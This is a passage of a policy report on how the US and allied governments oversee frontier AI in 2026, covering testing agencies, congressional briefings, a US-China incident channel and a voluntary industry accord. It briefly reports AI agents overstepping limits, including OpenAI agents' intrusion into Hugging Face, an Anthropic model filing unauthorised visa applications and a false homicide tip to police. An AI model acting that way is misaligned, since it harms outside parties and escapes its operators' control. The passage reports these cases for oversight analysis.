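The buying rules and the testing methods had the same deadline, so officials had to write rules for bringing in new models before they had agreed how to test them. A later deadline for the buying rules would have fixed this, but it would also have left security staff using older models than those available to the public, a gap that agencies must close under the memorandum.

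Much of the restraint applies to suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially change a system troops depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. These terms reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They address the real danger of a soldier losing a tool in combat, but they do little to protect people outside the government whom the tool might harm.

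Memorandum 11 also replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which had made Commerce's testing centre the developers' main contact with the government. Trump addressed the new memorandum to 15 officials, but not to the commerce secretary. The centre kept its agreements with developers but lost the presidential instruction that had placed it, a civilian office, between the companies and the spy agencies.

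#### The argument for being first

Clayton argued for speed in October, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He said that falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, and that a leading country could handle them better.

A lead over rivals helped in April, when Anthropic could let the makers of important software start fixing flaws before those rivals had a model comparable to Mythos. If a Chinese spy service had had such a model first, the first sign might have been a series of computer break-ins.

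But the argument works only if three other things are true: the leader uses its head start for defence, the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's model, and the effort to stay ahead does not create more danger than it removes. Memorandum 11 addresses copying by telling agencies to help developers resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The Hugging Face attack is an example of danger from the leader's own work, and no lead over an adversary would have prevented it.

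Officials who accept Clayton's argument should therefore want to know how long the American lead is and how defenders use that time. If the lead is six months and a small water plant needs a year to replace its equipment, racing to keep the lead does not protect that plant.

### Securitization

International relations scholars have studied what happens when politicians start treating a subject as a security matter. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde defined securitization as presenting an issue as a threat to survival, in a way that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. A speech alone is only an attempt, or "securitizing move", which succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can bargain and object, but they accepted that some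 threats leave no alternative.

By this definition, the United States had only partly securitized AI by the autumn of 2026. Trump had called fears about the technology a "hoax". Bessent, the official most alarmed in April, called AI leaders' warnings about human survival alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. The June order let developers refuse a review. The Fable letter, which came closest to an emergency measure, lasted 18 days. American officials use their strongest language about losing the lead to China, so they have tried hardest to securitize the race.

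Critics argue that treating AI as a security matter narrows attention to hacking and weapons, hides decisions, encourages a race, and crowds out other concerns such as jobs, rights and children's safety. The American evidence supports some of these claims better than others.

The order narrows attention more than Clayton's new group does. Under the order, a model can qualify as a covered frontier model only through its hacking ability, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the order is mainly about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. At its first meeting, the group put biosecurity and "model control and accountability" on its agenda alongside cybersecurity. The agenda doesn't show how much work each subject will get, but the group's report will.

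The claim about hidden decisions is the best supported. The NSA's benchmark is secret, the White House has not published its framework for reviewing models, and Memorandum 11 calls for a classified annex. But Lutnick's letters to Anthropic, which came from an economic department, were also private, and Biden's memorandum had a classified annex too. An administration can decide in private through almost any agency, though security agencies make this easier because they don't need to give a special reason for secrecy.

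The order of events suggests that security fears did not cause the race. Vance was already urging speed in Paris in February 2025, 14 months before Mythos, mainly for economic reasons. The administration later imposed its few restraints, including the limits on Mythos and the 30-day review, because it feared misuse. Security arguments have since given officials another reason to hurry, but the economic reasons would probably remain without them.

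The claim that security crowds out other concerns is the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence of what officials would otherwise have done. Clayton's group passed the effects on workers to the Labor Department, which holds none of the group's four leading posts. This may be sensible, because Labor employs people who study jobs, but it would look worse if nothing came back from Labor. The FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect young users of companion chatbots, and Ferguson now leads one of the group's committees. Critics would need figures showing that agencies moved staff from civil rights or child protection to work on frontier models, and nobody seems to have published any.

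#### Why not leave it to the security agencies?

Those who want security agencies to lead reply that only these agencies can act quickly, know the relevant secrets and have the standing to make companies and presidents listen.

The claim about speed is weak. The NSA and its partners finished their framework on time, but the economic departments took the two fastest actions of 2026, Bessent's meeting with the bank chiefs and Lutnick's letter about Fable.

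Some tests depend on facts that only cleared specialists know, which is a good reason to have security agencies test models. That does not mean they should also decide how to respond to the results, just as a hospital laboratory can analyse a blood sample without choosing the treatment.

The standing of an agency or official depends on the audience. A president will usually take a call from his intelligence director, and a general may trust a classified report more than a published one. Bankers and power companies saw Bessent as "a sober actor", according to one of Axios' sources, and he did not need a spy agency's reputation. Some foreign governments and customers may trust a model less if they believe that American intelligence controls its release, which would also hurt the developers.

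### The British institute's change of name

Britain is a useful test of whether the word "security" has the effects critics fear, because it renamed its AI institute without moving it to another department. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Any such effects should appear in the institute's later work.

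| Critics' prediction | What happened at the institute |
|---|---|
| A narrower set of risks | The government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but research on persuasion and emotional reliance continued |
| Less openness | It went on publishing results, including detailed ones on Mythos |
| More emphasis on a race | Ministers presented the change as a way to support economic growth; the institute kept testing models for danger |
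| Less attention to children | A new team with the Home Office began to study criminal uses of AI, including child sexual abuse images |

The clearest change was that the institute explicitly dropped bias as a focus, fifteen months after its launch. When the government launched it in November 2023, the institute was meant to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. After the change, someone rejected by a biased hiring system could no longer expect much help from the institute, though bias had never been a large part of its published work.

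The institute kept testing models for hacking, for help with chemical and biological weapons, and for the ability to act on their own, as it had before the change. It also kept working on subjects that few people would call security. In 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 participants on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in a survey that about a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the traditional safety problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

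The new name changed less than critics feared, because the institute had concentrated on severe dangers from the start and had close links to the security services under both names. It stayed in the science department, where its staff could publish most of their work and hire people who did not want careers in intelligence. The case therefore does not show what would have happened if ministers had moved it to an intelligence agency.

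The American centre dropped "safety" from its name four months after the British institute did. It stayed in the Commerce Department and later stopped publishing its research as the White House built closer ties with it. The two civilian bodies have similar jobs and changed their names in similar ways, but they ended up with very different levels of openness. This is probably due more to who controls publication than to their names or parent departments.

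### Choosing a lead

A government that knows what it wants to do should give the lead to an agency with the power to do it. The Treasury could lead urgent repairs to software that banks share, while the NSA and the FBI are better equipped to deal with foreign spies trying to steal a model. If the right measure is still unclear, someone close to the president should coordinate, with the authority to settle disputes and a short deadline for handing the work to an agency.

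Whichever agency leads, the one that judges a model should not have the only say if it also wants to use that model. The NSA is in this position under Executive Order 14409. A second agency could receive the same evidence and have the right to send the president a written objection. These objections could remain secret, but the government should publish the number sent each year.

It also helps to give a formal role to an agency with a different idea of harm. The Labor Department could send Clayton's group a chapter on jobs instead of just receiving a referral, and civil rights officials could comment on plans for watching how people use models. This might slow the group down by a few days, but in an emergency the group could act first and hear from them within a week.

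Moving responsibility to a civilian agency works only if the experts and money move with it. Congress showed this in 1987, when it partly reversed Reagan's directive NSDD-145 but left most of the experts and money at the NSA. Wiles may face the same choice in February. If she hands incident reporting to CISA, the agency will need staff with clearances to read the NSA's findings, a budget for the extra work, and someone on duty at weekends to take developers' calls.

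## Informing legislatures and other governments

Whichever agency leads, its plans depend on people it does not command. Congress has to approve new funding or laws, and allied governments have to protect banks and networks that connect to American ones. A rival government has to believe that a break-in by a runaway AI agent was an accident. Many of these people cannot check what they hear, because they lack clearance to read the evidence, permission to use the model, or specialists to test it. About two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) pointed out that nobody could be sure the model deserved its reputation, since so few people had seen it.

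### Secret briefings of Congress

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance because they hold elected office. Their aides need clearances, and many lack them, so a senator may attend a technical briefing on a model without the one person in the office who understands it. Briefings take place in secure rooms. Members leave their phones outside, and they usually leave their notes in the room when the briefing ends.

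About 70 senators attended a classified briefing on AI on 11 July 2023. *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of 'existential' threat*, by Elkind, called it their first. According to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*, the briefers included the deputy defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the agency that analyses satellite images, and the White House science adviser. All four worked for the administration, so senators learned about the government's use of AI from people they were supposed to oversee. Elkind reported that most senators left confident about the American position.

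After a classified briefing, members of Congress can question officials, change the law or refuse money, but they cannot tell voters why. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, although their own chamber can punish or expel them. The intelligence committees can also vote to publish classified information. In 2018 the House committee voted to publish a memorandum on FBI surveillance, and President Trump chose not to object.

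Members rarely go that far. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later from a leak. A senator who doubted an NSA test of an AI model would face the same secrecy rules and would have nobody to repeat the test. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Congress's auditors can study how an agency tested a model, but they have no laboratory to run their own tests, and neither does the rest of Congress.

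### The Hinton briefing

A private briefing can be unclassified. On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited members to a closed meeting with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the meeting was planned to last one hour and include two other speakers, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

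Hinton told members of Congress they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said AI was now designing better AI and called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl". His estimate of a year is hard to act on because no test would show a senator that the time was up. Cotra's evidence was more useful for oversight because she could describe what specific agents had done on specific days.

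Hinton repeated his warning to reporters as he left, so closing the meeting mainly kept the members' questions private. That has some value, because a senator can then admit to not knowing what an AI agent is. But the meeting produced no transcript or sworn testimony, and only one Republican senator came, according to Fourlis's HuffPost Greece article *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Sanders said afterwards that members felt a growing urgency, as Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reported. With only one Republican senator there, the meeting is weak evidence that the urgency had spread to both parties.

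### What Congress asked for and got

Congress asked several precise questions about the administration's testing in 2026 and got few public answers.

| Request | What became public |
|---|---|
| June: four House members ask Lutnick who tested the models in the Fable order and what Anthropic saw | At a July hearing, Kessler referred to the testing centre but described no test of Amazon's finding |
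| August: members ask why the testing centre stopped publishing its research | No reason |
| 30 November: two House Democrats ask for a classified briefing on encryption | Nothing about whether it took place |

Officials may have said more in classified briefings, but they could have answered some of these questions publicly. A department can say who ran a test, when they ran it, and whether the developer saw the results, without revealing any of the test's tasks.

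Congress could make such answers a condition of funding, for example by holding back part of a testing budget until the agency reports how many models it has examined and how many developers have declined. This works best when an agency is asking for new money.

Some senators preferred a new law. In September, Ted Cruz said he was working with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, on a bill about catastrophic biological or nuclear risks. Semafor reported that AI developers and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished draft.

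### A parliament that relies on open reports

Most members of the British Parliament never receive a secret briefing. Nine members, drawn from both houses, sit on the Intelligence and Security Committee and can examine classified material. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, and asterisks mark the cuts in the published version.

Everyone else relies on public evidence, including UK AISI's test results. An MP can quote those results in debate, show them to an academic and question the government's testers about them in public. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months. A US senator may learn more about one model from a classified briefing, but has fewer ways to use that information.

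The British arrangement depends on AISI continuing to publish. AISI is part of a government department, and MPs cannot tell what it has left out. Open reports are still better than secret briefings for informing a legislature about how dangerous AI models are becoming in general, because hundreds of members can use them. Secret briefings make sense for the few questions that depend on details of an unrepaired flaw or information from a spy.

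### How allies reacted to Mythos

Britain had an advantage over other allies because AISI had tested the model. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech in New York. The Bank's group on the resilience of financial firms was also arranging an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. The Treasury and the financial conduct regulator were to attend, along with the NCSC, a cyber agency that could tell the banks what to repair.

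Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos an "unknown unknown" at meetings of the International Monetary Fund. The phrase conveyed that the danger was hard to assess, but Canadian banks could not act on it.

Anthropic planned to give selected British banks the model within days. The Next Web concluded that allies might get it before the American government did, though the same article reported that parts of the US intelligence community were already testing it. Washington could also cut off allied access, as the Fable order did in June, and a foreign bank had no say in that decision even if it had a contract and a willing supplier.

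#### The European Commission's powers

The European Union can demand information by law, but the Commission could not yet enforce such a demand when Anthropic announced Mythos. The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

The Commission can now require documents from a developer, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has started with the mildest of these powers, sending its first binding requests for information. Each request must state its purpose, what the company must supply and the deadline. The Commission can fine a company that gives a false or incomplete answer.

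When the Commission requests information, it gets the developer's own account, which may be accurate but is not an independent test. The law also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, so the Commission can get a warning before the model is finished. The threshold measures computing power rather than danger, so the notice would not show whether the model could hack into a bank.

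The larger gap is that these duties apply only to models that developers place on the European market. If a developer withholds its most dangerous model from European customers, the Commission may have no right to ask about it, even though an attacker elsewhere could use the model against a European hospital.

### What a government without access can do

A government that cannot use the newest model can start by testing its systems with the best publicly available one. In April, officials in a small country could have run Claude Opus 4.6, which had come second to Mythos in AISI's simulated attack, against copies of their own hospital networks. If it got in, they would have known what to repair without waiting for Mythos, though a failed attack would have taught them little about what Mythos could do.

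Governments without access to a model can also ask an ally that has it to run a few tests. The ally would not have to hand over the model, and the country asking would have to share details only of a system it was worried about. A better option for several small countries is to buy together. One contract for a dozen national health services would give a developer a reason to answer their questions, though it would not protect them from an American export order.

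### The US-China incident channel

Allies can share secrets with some confidence, but China and the United States each suspect the other of hacking, so a warning from one to the other has to work without much trust.

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States on about 20 September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and each government published an account of the meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

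| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The differences are small, even though the White House announced that the leaders had agreed on Trump's term and the Chinese text kept the old one. The two leaders sounded further apart in their own statements. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

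Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps on 17 November. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), described the main dispute as being over who decides whether a threat is serious, because China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

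The same commentary cites a CNN report that, that spring, an American analyst's chatbot falsely indicated that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The commentary suggests that the CNN story prompted the AI talks, but the only evidence is that they came two days after it. The case also shows a limit of the channel, because officials who believe a false report have no reason to use it.

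#### Did the November exchange take place?

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent promised on 10 November that the next meeting would cover testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 then gave 27 November as the date of the next formal dialogue in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government seems to have announced that this session took place. The leaders therefore loosely met the deadline, but there is no public sign that specialists settled who would answer an alert about a serious incident.

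Bessent made the clearest claim from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi asked for AI in general to stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have yet to decide what counts as a major operation. Biden and Xi made a narrower but firmer promise in November 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

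Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Chinese ministries objected, but the leaders still met. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### How Chinese authorities treat the risk

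Chinese officials have warned of the dangers of advanced AI in strong terms for some time. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That September, a standards committee under the national internet regulator published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Its listed risks include loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance and sets no penalties.

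China's binding rules, by contrast, mainly concern what a model writes. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. A national standard for these services lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". China therefore has a compulsory check before release, which the United States lacks, but a model that was good at hacking could pass it.

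Some Chinese tests for severe dangers are public. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published risk tests of many Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed its "red lines". That result is out of date because Mythos appeared nine months later.

State media have presented the new dialogue as a way to assess risks together and handle emergencies. 千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a reprinted commentary, also used the dialogue to criticise barriers to technology and trade. Chinese officials have an interest in linking safety to access to American chips, and Bessent has an interest in describing Chinese models as "dangerous" while he defends the American lead, but these interests don't show that the stated fears are insincere.

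### What to tell a rival

A warning can be useful without containing much information. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could start a war. The agreement did not require them to explain how their weapons worked.

If an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital, the warning could give the time the attack began, the internet addresses it came from, what the agent's owner had done to stop it, and a contact for technical questions. The hospital could compare the time and addresses with its own records. The sender would not disclose the model, the tasks it was attempting, or any unrepaired flaw it used in other systems. If the hospital needed to know about a flaw to fix it, the sender could describe the repair and leave out the attack code.

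Testing methods are also fairly safe to share. Advice on isolating a test network, or on how many times to repeat a task, would help a rival avoid accidents without making its models much better at attacking. The tasks themselves should stay secret, like those in the NSA's benchmark.

A rival might use the channel to excuse a deliberate attack as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubted that either capital could currently reassure the other in such a case. A quick warning would help, because it is more believable before the victim has noticed anything than after an accusation. A promise to stop the activity within minutes would also help, because the victim could verify that it had stopped.

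But a government can only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the US government might have had nothing to tell China until then. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. China already has some of these rules. Since November 2025, operators there have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is still studying the question.

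### Making a secret finding checkable

The easiest method is for the agency to publish a declassified summary with the kind of detail that AISI gave about Mythos. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, as Anthropic did for unrepaired flaws. This takes a few days of work by the testers and the officials who review classified material. Readers still have to trust the agency's choice of facts, so a summary can expose a careless claim but not a dishonest one. Some of the published details may also help an attacker.

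Joint testing gives a second government its own evidence. The American and British institutes did this in late 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results. Joint testing requires the developer's consent, another trained team and several weeks, and it reveals the secret tasks to more people. The benefit depends on how independent the teams are. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If they share so many tasks that their results are bound to match half the time and are unrelated otherwise, both will miss it 12 percent of the time. Each team should therefore write some of its own tasks.

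Cleared outside reviewers can read all the classified evidence and report on whether it supports the conclusions. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog, did this for the NSA's collection of telephone records. Officials had credited the programme with helping to stop terrorist plots. The board examined the secret cases and reported in January 2014 that it had found none in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An agency's own summary would probably not have revealed this. Congress ended the programme in its existing form the following year.

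Reviewers are the hardest of the three to arrange. Clearances take months, the right experts are scarce, and the government can delay their access or dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of that same board, which left it with too few members to function fully. Fixed terms, a budget from Congress, and a right to publish an unclassified opinion by a set date would help.

Congress has no testers of its own, so it would gain most from reviewers with security clearances, while allies such as Britain can contribute to joint tests. China would not accept a reviewer cleared by Washington or, for now, a shared test of an unreleased model. The remaining option is to give China a summary, which will persuade Chinese officials only if it includes times and addresses they can find in their own records.

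## Keeping attention after the alarm

Hotlines, summaries and outside reviewers all need people to run them after news coverage fades. The United States had built some of this capacity before Mythos and then dropped part of it. When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

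### What makes attention last

Public interest usually fades whether or not anyone has solved the problem, as the issue-attention cycle predicts. A government is more likely to keep working on the problem if it has a budget line, permanent staff, a legal duty, a fixed reporting date and an outside body that would notice if the work stopped.

A budget line is a sum that the legislature sets aside for one named purpose. An agency head who pays for AI testing from general funds can quietly move the money a year later. If the testing has its own budget line, Congress can see the change and object. But budgets take a year or more to prepare, so a new office must start with borrowed money and staff.

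Permanent staff keep the skills and contacts that an office builds during a crisis. But new US federal employees start on probation, when agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that probation also covers people who move between agencies and some who are promoted to management. If an office hires everyone during one burst of attention, its staff therefore have the least protection in their first year or two, when interest may be falling.

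The strength of a legal duty depends on who can cancel it. Trump ended Biden's reporting rules for AI developers by signing an executive order, but repealing a statute takes votes in both houses of Congress.

When a report is due on a fixed date, people notice if it is missing. The chair of the Federal Reserve has to testify to Congress twice a year, even when the economy is calm. A testing centre could be required to report to Congress every six months on how many models it had tested and how many developers had refused testing.

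The outside body might be an auditor, a legislative committee or a group of companies that rely on the work. It has to know what should be done and by when, and it also needs protection. For example, the privacy board that exposed weak claims about the NSA's telephone records could do little after Trump removed three of its members.

### The American testing centre

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $300,000 a year, including office space and equipment, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The British institute's alignment research fund alone, at £15 million, is larger than the American centre's annual budget.

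Testing AI agents is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only an agent's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still reach the right answer, so testers now have to examine every step.

In early 2025 most of the centre's employees were on probation, and Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was looking for federal jobs to eliminate. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes the centre's escape from cuts to pushback from Congress, support in the technology industry and the technical expertise of its staff.

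The centre has not had steady leadership. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 after about a year, according to South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course*. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was also the centre's acting director. Three months is too short to take a budget request from first draft to a vote, so nobody has been in the post long enough to argue for more money.

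The centre stopped publishing reports in June. Unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said Cairncross and other officials had told it to stop while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. White House officials also had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The order's last deadline passed on 1 August, but in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. If the officials had set an end date when they ordered the halt, someone would have had to decide in August whether to extend it.

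#### Answering to the White House

The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that if the centre moved closer to the president, it would lose its independence and its findings might be altered. Others think the move would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some force, because an independent test is of little use if nobody with authority reads it. In the Fable dispute, a tester with direct access to the White House might have been able to check Amazon's claim before Commerce sent its letter.

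So far the evidence favours the critics. Officials have stopped the centre's reports and had it withdraw an announcement, while the extra money and influence are still only hoped for. A larger budget request, a permanent director and a return to publishing would be good reasons to revise this judgement.

The informality is a problem under either reading because it may leave no record of who asked for a change to a report. A written agreement could give the White House each result two weeks early and then let the centre publish an unclassified version. The president's advisers would get advance warning, and Congress would notice if the reports stopped.

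### The White House Accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September relies on the companies to check themselves. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Zuckerberg for Meta. The other signers were Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, did not sign.

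The two-page document has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry. They should also stop models from breaking into other systems.
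2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. The four layers also give the government no right to see the auditor's findings. A company could receive a damning report, show it to its board and not publish it, and still comply with all four layers.

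The FTC may offer an indirect route to enforcement. It had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. If a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could perhaps sue it for deceiving consumers. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an auditor and ignored the advice.

Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who helps lead the research group AI Now, criticized the new accord as vaguer than the voluntary commitments companies made under Biden. Those commitments included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, she told the Associated Press, whose article América TeVé carried in Spanish. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that a company could put undue pressure on evaluators, whether they were employees or contractors.

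Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). A proposal already before Congress offered one way to answer Steele's objection. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in July six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits by auditors whom the Commerce Department would accredit. A company would still have a say in who audited it, but an auditor who was too lenient with clients could lose its accreditation.

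#### The dates set on 3 December

In October the Associated Press asked the White House how the government would supervise the accord and did not get a direct answer. The 3 December meeting set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement. The checks in the last column are suggestions, because the statement as reported does not require the companies to publish proof.

| Commitment | Date | What an outsider could check |
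|---|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, what the contract covers and who can end it |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The name of its head, the number of staff and whom they report to |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement itself |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The text of the standards, and whether all six companies use the same ones |
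| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The committee's members, its written duties and the date of the meeting |

The last commitment is the weakest, because the companies say only that they "will aim" to hold the meeting by then. The minimum standards are the hardest to check, because if a company keeps them private, nobody outside it can tell whether the standards it met were demanding.

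Some companies will be easier to check than others. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed, and listed companies usually publish what their board committees do and who sits on them. Anthropic has issued a prospectus for its planned share sale. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers have a reason to make sure that anything it writes there about its auditor is true.

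The companies' earlier answers also suggest whose announcements to look for first. In October OpenAI said it was completing contracts with independent safety evaluators, and Anthropic said it was bringing in outside evaluators. Meta pointed to work on its board's governance. Nvidia and Musk's company did not reply to the Associated Press, so the public would learn more from an announcement by either of them than from one by the other three.

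Even a company that meets every date will have shown only that the parts exist. Its auditor may have had only a month to work, and its board may review compliance on the day the minimum standards take effect. A second review in the summer, using the auditor's findings, would show more about whether the controls work. Clayton's task force may no longer exist to request one, since its 120-day term could end on 12 February.

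### Incident reports after Anthropic's disclosures

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report incidents involving their models, after Anthropic disclosed several of its own. One of its models had submitted a visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August, while the company was testing it. An official said the department processed none of them and nobody had hacked its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

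*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the task force's full statement. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then remedy any harm. They must also cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and add safeguards against a repeat. The task force expected Anthropic to inform the public as well as the organisations involved.

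According to the statement, this process is "not optional" and is a "critical national security obligation", which explains why some accounts call the reports mandatory. But the statement cites no statute or regulation, and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what penalties or enforcement a company would face for failing to report. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the September accord. None of the accord's four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government, and companies that did not sign it have made no commitments.

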